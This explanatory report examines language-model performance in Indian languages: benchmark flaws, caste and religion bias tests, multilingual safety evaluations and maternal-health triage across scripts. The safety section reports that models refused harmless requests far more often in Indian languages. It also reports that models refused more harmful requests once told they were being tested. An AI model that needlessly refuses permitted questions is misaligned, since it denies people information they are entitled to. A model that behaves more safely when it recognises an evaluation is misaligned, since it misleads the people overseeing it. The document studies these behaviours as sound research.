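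Faulty tests account for some of the reported differences. *IndicIFEval* (2026) found that models followed instructions best in Hindi among 14 Indian languages. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat examined its scoring program and found 2,171 items on which it silently failed to check an instruction. The part meant to count a given letter replaced Indian letters with random Latin ones. The two groups also removed more than 3,500 questions from the original MILU, mostly because the questions were incomplete, and the three models they retested each gained about 1.5 points.

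### Does more text close the gap?

NVIDIA and AI4Bharat also ran an experiment that comes close to testing Gupta's claim about data. They machine-translated English documents into the 22 scheduled languages, which gave them 2.8 trillion tokens. Then they trained a model further on 200 billion tokens at a time, varying how many were in Indian languages.

The model's MILU score rose from 58.8% to 61.1% when its Indian-language training text was tripled from 20 billion to 60 billion tokens, and its average over four tests rose from 63.1 to 65.6. There was only one training run for each amount, so chance may account for part of these small gains. The experiment covered 12 of the larger languages, where a model already has a fair amount of text to learn from. The first billion words could matter far more in Bodo or Santali, and the specialised translators' scores suggest that targeted training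 can achieve a lot there.

A larger model can help at least as much. In IndicGenBench, the smallest version of PaLM 2 averaged 24.0 on translation into Indian languages, and the largest averaged 47.5.

### Is translating English answers enough?

Gupta's argument implies that it isn't. IndicGenBench is a poor place to test this, because most of its questions began in English and many have nothing to do with India. One Punjabi item asks about the purpose of Operation Glory, an exchange of war dead after the Korean War. A Konkani item praises someone's work in urban education in Atlanta. Singh and colleagues accept that the benchmark may miss India-specific entities and nuances of language. The problem is widespread. In *Analysis of Indic Language Capabilities in LLMs*, Vaidya, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) reviewed 14 evaluations and found that most of the datasets were direct translations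 of English ones.

These evaluations test the separate steps of going from Marathi through English and back, but none compares a model that does this with one that answers directly in Marathi. The results are less favourable to Gupta than one might expect.

The first step is to translate the question into English, and models are usually better at translating into English than out of it. The second step is to answer in English, which also tends to work better, even for questions about India. On IndicQuest v2, all ten models that NVIDIA and AI4Bharat tested scored higher in English, averaging 59.2 against 49.8 in Indian languages. The gap was only 3.7 points for Gemma 4 31B and 3.0 for Meta's Muse Glimmer, so the best models have less to gain from translating the question first. Part of the gap may also come from the questions, which the benchmark's makers wrote in English and then translated.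 However, Ying and colleagues, whom NVIDIA and AI4Bharat cite, found that models do better when the language of a question matches its cultural setting.

The last step, translating from English, is the weakest. When NVIDIA and AI4Bharat had leading models translate test questions from English, native speakers rejected 27% of the translations that an automatic check had passed. They rejected under 5% in Nepali but more than half in Tamil. Typical mistakes in the trial translations were dropping the "except" from "all of the following except" and using one everyday word for both "theory" and "hypothesis". In a genetics question, R and r can become the same letter because Indian scripts have no capitals. Some of these mistakes could ruin a test question but not an ordinary answer, though a missing "not" in medical advice could be dangerous.

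A model that answers directly still faces this difficulty, because it has to write in Tamil or Bodo. For Bodo, having Gemma reply in English and IndicTrans2 translate the reply would probably produce better-written answers than having Gemma write in Bodo. For Hindi, with a strong model, translating through English offers little and adds two chances for error. So Gupta's view looks right for the big languages but premature for the smallest ones.

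Gupta's claim about local knowledge has stronger support. *BhashaBench V1* (Devane, Nauman and colleagues, 2025) uses 74,166 questions from Indian exams in farming, law, finance and Ayurveda, the traditional Indian system of medicine. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 76% right in law and 60% in Ayurveda. About 70% of the questions were in English and the rest in Hindi, so poor language skills can't explain much of that difference. The model's training data probably included far less about Ayurveda than about law, and translating its answers would not have made them more correct.

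## What studies of fairness, safety and use show

In his June 2023 interview with Das, Gupta discussed how addressing AI bias differs between India and the West. Digital Watch's summary, *Google’s efforts to enhance Indian language data and combat AI bias*, adds that Google's language model had already picked up local prejudices, including gender bias, and that Google had created a benchmark for bias in Indian languages. It attributes these points to Google rather than to Gupta.

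In 2021 Gupta told ACM that deep learning methods still fail "in spectacular ways", and gave fairness as an example. In the abstract of a talk for the SPM Summit conference, he wrote that problems of safety, fairness and transparency are "further amplified" when AI has to serve over a billion people in India and the Global South. Google announced Project Bindi in 2022 to find and reduce fairness problems in public language models (Inc42's *Google Launches ‘Project Bindi’ To Counter Social Biases In AI Models* (2022)).

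### Caste, tribe and religion

For *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021), Sambasivan, Arnesen and other researchers at Google interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers who work with marginalised communities, and reviewed Indian AI deployments and policies going back to 2009. They grouped their findings into three themes.

Data often misrepresents people. About half of Indians had no internet access at the time, most of them women, villagers or Adivasis (members of India's indigenous tribes). Data can also be wrong about the people it includes, because women borrow phones and male heads of household answer surveys for them. Interviewees also worried about safety apps filled with reports from middle-class users. The reports tended to mark Muslim and Dalit areas as unsafe (Dalits are ranked lowest in the caste system), and police might then patrol those areas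 more heavily.

Another theme is the distance between AI developers and the people their systems affect. Interviewees described Indian AI engineers as largely men from privileged castes and classes, and said companies treat Indian users as test subjects with little recourse when something goes wrong. The last theme is uncritical enthusiasm for AI, which Indian institutions adopt early in high-stakes areas, with too few journalists, researchers and activists to scrutinise it.

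American fairness researchers mostly study race and gender. In India, a lender's model that has no field for caste can still infer it from a surname, an occupation or a neighbourhood, and spending on beef or pork can reveal religion. A team that checks only for racial and gender bias would miss bias by caste or religion. Researchers can use interviews like these to learn which harms to look for, but not how common the harms are, especially as Sambasivan and colleagues chose people who already worked on injustice.

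Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India argued at India's AI summit in 2026 that Western AI overlooks caste. An earlier study had found some evidence for this. *Indian-BhED* (Khandelwal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models favoured stereotypes about Indian groups over sentences that contradicted them. GPT-2, GPT-2 Large and GPT-3.5 favoured the stereotype 63–79% of the time for caste and 69–72% for religion, compared with 50% for a model with no preference. Most of the models tested favoured stereotypes more often for caste and religion than for gender and race.

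### INDIC-BIAS

Nawale, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *FairI Tales*, built a much larger test, INDIC-BIAS. The team includes Khapra, whose laboratory AI4Bharat led the work. The test covers 85 identity groups: 24 castes, 12 religions, 30 regional groups and 19 tribes. Annotators and sociologists drew up more than 1,800 topics, GPT-4o turned them into scenarios, and people checked the 20,000 that went into the test. There are three tasks:

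- **Plausibility:** the model reads two scenarios that differ only in the group named, such as a Hindu or a Muslim pickpocket, and picks the more plausible one.
- **Judgment:** the model decides which of two people did something good or bad, in a story that gives no grounds for choosing.
- **Generation:** the model writes advice or a report, and another model checks whether it treats groups equally and whether it matches them with stereotypes.

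In the first two tasks, a model should decline to choose. When it does choose, the researchers rank the groups by how often it picks them, once for good scenarios and once for bad ones, and subtract the good-scenario rank from the bad-scenario rank. A group that ranked 15th for winning scholarships and 2nd for picking pockets would score −13, a strong negative bias.

Nawale and colleagues tested 14 models from Meta, Google, Mistral and OpenAI. On average, the models were biased against Dalits and people from Bihar, Jharkhand and the North East, and in favour of Brahmins, the traditional priestly caste. In plausibility scenarios about crime, the models chose Dalits in nearly 70% of their pairings and Brahmins in less than 35%. Across all tasks, the models linked a group with its stereotype more than half the time, while random answers would do so a third of the time.

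The wording of the question made a large difference. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro declined to choose in 83% of the judgment stories about caste and bad behaviour, but in only 8% of the equivalent plausibility questions. Developers may have trained it to avoid accusing anyone without training it to avoid the underlying comparison. All 14 models tested are now old, and the forced choice makes them look worse than they might in ordinary use. Refusals rose when the researchers added "none of the above" as an option.

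The example prompts are in English, so these prejudices can affect Indians who never write to a model in an Indian language. More Hindi training data would not necessarily remove the prejudices and could add more, since people write prejudiced things in Hindi too. Gupta's remedy for the language gap would therefore, at best, only partly address bias.

### Is a model less safe in Hindi than in English?

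Safety tests usually send a model harmful requests and count how many it refuses. Good tests also include harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones.

Public AI institutes, led by Singapore's, ran one of the broadest comparisons. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, with Telugu the only Indian one. Safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English, but stayed within about 10–15% of the English results. In Telugu, the models sometimes gave a warning followed by part of the harmful instructions.

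Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, tested Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B with 75 harmful requests. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, seven in Hindi and eight in Bengali. Software did both the translating and the scoring, and a few mistakes in either could change these numbers a lot.

The most informative comparison is by Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*. They gave four open models the same 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. The table shows how often each model refused, with the five Indian languages averaged.

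| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, Indian languages | Harmless, English | Harmless, Indian languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.9% | 83.1% | 1.0% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.9% | 68.4% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 75.9% | 69.4% | 2.5% | 9.8% |
| Sarvam-M | 82.4% | 79.1% | 1.5% | 5.4% |

On average, the four models refused only slightly fewer harmful requests in Indian languages (75.0% against 77.8%), but Qwen3 was clearly less safe in them, while Gemma was more cautious. Wrong refusals are the more consistent problem. All four models refused harmless requests at least three times as often in Indian languages, and Gemma refused 14.5% of harmless requests in Kannada. When a model refuses an ordinary question in Kannada, the person asking loses the access to information that Gupta wants them to have.

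Some Telugu responses may have been wrongly counted as refusals. A model scored the responses, and a native speaker who checked 320 of its Telugu labels disagreed with 68. In all 68 cases, the tested model had complied but the scoring model had recorded a refusal.

Garg and colleagues mainly studied whether models behave differently when they are being tested. Telling the models that they were taking a safety test raised refusals of harmful requests by 14.4 points in Indian languages and 10.6 in English, which erased the average gap between them. A Hindi safety test that is easy to recognise as a test may therefore make a model look safer than it is for Hindi speakers in daily use.

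*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) compared the answers of ten models in 12 Indian languages. Native speakers translated 500 prompts about caste, religion, politics, health and other subjects, including 125 harmless ones. The choice of model seems to affect safety more than the choice among these languages. xAI's Grok-3 gave unsafe answers 1% of the time, compared with 50% for Alibaba's old Qwen 1.5. Models gave more safe answers in Hindi and Marathi than in Odia, Kannada and Punjabi, where they were more often vague or refused to answer.

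Only 12.8% of prompts got the same safety label in all 12 languages, but this figure probably exaggerates the inconsistency between languages. GPT-4o assigned the labels, and it agreed only moderately with human annotators. Even if a model behaved identically in every language, a scorer that independently mislabelled one answer in ten would get all 12 labels right for only 28% of prompts (0.9^12).

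### Why fluency doesn't guarantee safety

A model gets most of its fluency from predicting huge amounts of text. Developers then train it on a much smaller set of examples and graded answers to teach it what to refuse and how to help. Garg and colleagues note that English often makes up more than 90% of the data at both stages.

Safety training in English carries over to Hindi only as far as the model processes a Hindi request like its English equivalent. Where the match is poor, a model may answer a harmful request in fluent Hindi instead of refusing it. It can also refuse a harmless Kannada question that resembles something it was trained to avoid. Some harms are also missing from the English examples. Gaikwad points out that translation loses slang, religious references, code-mixing and local euphemisms. A translated safety test may therefore miss the insults that people actually use.

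Developers can add safety examples in each language or put a separate filter in front of the model. *IndicGuard*, a filter for Indian languages, blocked none of the safe but sensitive requests in a standard test set (*IndicGuard* (2026)). That is encouraging about wrong refusals, but a filter can't correct a wrong medical answer that looks harmless.

### Messages from pregnant women

Mistakes could matter most in health. For *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) worked with an Indian nonprofit that answers questions about pregnancy and newborn babies on WhatsApp. They had models sort 3,153 past messages in English, Nepali and five Indian languages into emergencies, non-emergencies and messages with too little information. Users wrote 82% of the Hindi messages in Latin letters.

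The table gives averages for the four best models, which were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Qwen3-80B and DeepSeek-V3. The last two columns exclude English messages.

| Message and model's label | English | Native script | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, labelled correctly | 68.1% | 66.8% | 65.4% |
| Emergency, labelled non-emergency | 16.1% | 21.2% | 15.3% |
| Emergency, labelled too little information | 15.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
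| Non-emergency, labelled correctly | 77.3% | 83.4% | 67.4% |

The gap between scripts, which Khullar and colleagues call a safety blind spot, mostly affects ordinary questions. The models were much more likely to classify these as too vague when they were written in Latin letters. The most dangerous mistake, labelling an emergency as a non-emergency, was most common in native scripts. The models also missed about a third of emergencies in English, so they would still be poor at triage even if they performed as well in every language as they do in English.

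To check whether the script itself was responsible, the researchers translated 453 English health prompts into each language in both scripts. On average, models scored 5.4 points lower on the Latin-letter versions. They scored lower even on prompts they had apparently understood in both scripts, with 70.9 in Latin letters and 74.8 in native script. The native-script score was almost the same as the English one.

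The causes of the errors differed by language. One model had understood 73% of the real Hindi messages in Latin letters that it got wrong, but still chose the wrong label. In Telugu, 74% of the errors came from failing to understand the message. More Telugu data might well help with the Telugu errors, but the Hindi errors look more like a gap in training the model to act on what it has understood.

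A simple fix raised GPT-4o's detection of emergencies in Latin-letter messages from 64.3% to 69.3%. The models rechecked, in native script, only the messages they had classed as too vague. Rechecking every message this way reduced detection to 51.7%. Overall accuracy improved both times, so a developer who tested only that would have missed the drop.

Khullar and colleagues also estimate that the script gap could cause nearly two million extra errors at this one nonprofit. They multiplied the 41 million people its programmes have reached since 2014 by the share of messages in Latin letters and the average loss of accuracy. The estimate holds only if each of those people sent one message to an AI triage system. The study used past messages, and no patient received a model's decision.

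### What is on offer and who uses it

Gemini Live's support for 25 Indian languages and dialects is important for someone who speaks Maithili and can't read. But judging how much it helps her would also require knowing how often it interprets her speech correctly, how often its answers are right and whether she uses it again.

In the Kantar survey, 61% of respondents had never used AI. The survey dates from early 2025 or before, so it can serve only as a baseline for the languages Google has added since. With a simple random sample of 8,000, the margin of error would be only about one percentage point, so the lack of villagers is a much bigger problem. The other 39% had used AI, whereas Gupta said in April 2025 that nearly 30% had taken up tools like Gemini. He may have meant chatbots in particular.

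Repeating the survey with villages included would show whether AI use is spreading, but not whether language is the reason. Use could also spread because Google has given students free subscriptions, or because people's friends or employers use AI. A more convincing test would compare districts whose main language Gemini Live added early with similar districts whose language it added later.

The public evidence for the farming tools Gupta cites is mainly announcements and grants. A good trial of whether a tool raises farmers' incomes would assign whole villages to get it now or later, because neighbours share advice, and then compare harvests and spending. In health, Google has announced that a partner in its Amplify Initiative, which it is running with IIT Kharagpur, will build datasets on healthcare and safety in several Indian languages. These datasets could make better tests possible,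 but they don't show whether a tool helps the people who use it. Khullar and colleagues used messages from real patients, so their study comes closer to a field result, though they didn't follow anyone's treatment.

### Should an unreliable model speak more languages?

The main objection to Gupta's programme is that adding a language allows a biased or unreliable system to harm more people. Several of these findings support that objection. INDIC-BIAS documents prejudice in models, and Garg and colleagues found that some models refuse fewer harmful requests in Indian languages. *Better To Ask in English?* (2025) reports that models answered the same factual questions less accurately in 19 Indian languages than in English, even when the questions were about Indian regions. New users may also have fewer ways to check an answer. If Sambasivan and colleagues' interviewees are right about recourse,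 these users will also find it harder to complain.

The reply is that excluding people from the technology also does harm. Danish Pruthi, who helped create INDIC-BIAS, told Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* that he worries about technology that will "boost certain privileged sections of society and increase the divide." He has studied these models' biases and still wants them to work for more people. The low share of Indians who speak English supports his concern about access, but it doesn't show that people would be better off with the models available now.

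Keeping a model in English would also do little to protect the people INDIC-BIAS is about, because a recruiter can use an English-language model to screen a Dalit applicant who has never used AI. For decisions like this, the remedy is to test the system for caste bias or not use it, whatever languages it supports.

Whether a model's advice helps or harms people depends on what they would do without it. Suppose a pregnant woman describes a dangerous symptom and the model tells her that it isn't urgent. If she would otherwise have gone to a clinic, the model has put her at risk. If she would have stayed at home anyway, it has done less damage, and a correct answer might have saved her life. The safety studies compare Hindi with English, but answering this question requires comparing people who have the model with people who rely on a helpline, a health worker or nobody.

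Until someone makes that comparison, the case for adding languages is stronger for low-stakes uses, such as explaining a government form, than for triage without a nurse. Sambasivan and colleagues warn that adjusting models for local fairness can be "window dressing" if the affected communities have no power over how others use the models, so they would ask for more than accurate answers. At the least, a company that offers its assistant in Maithili should let people use Maithili to report bad answers.
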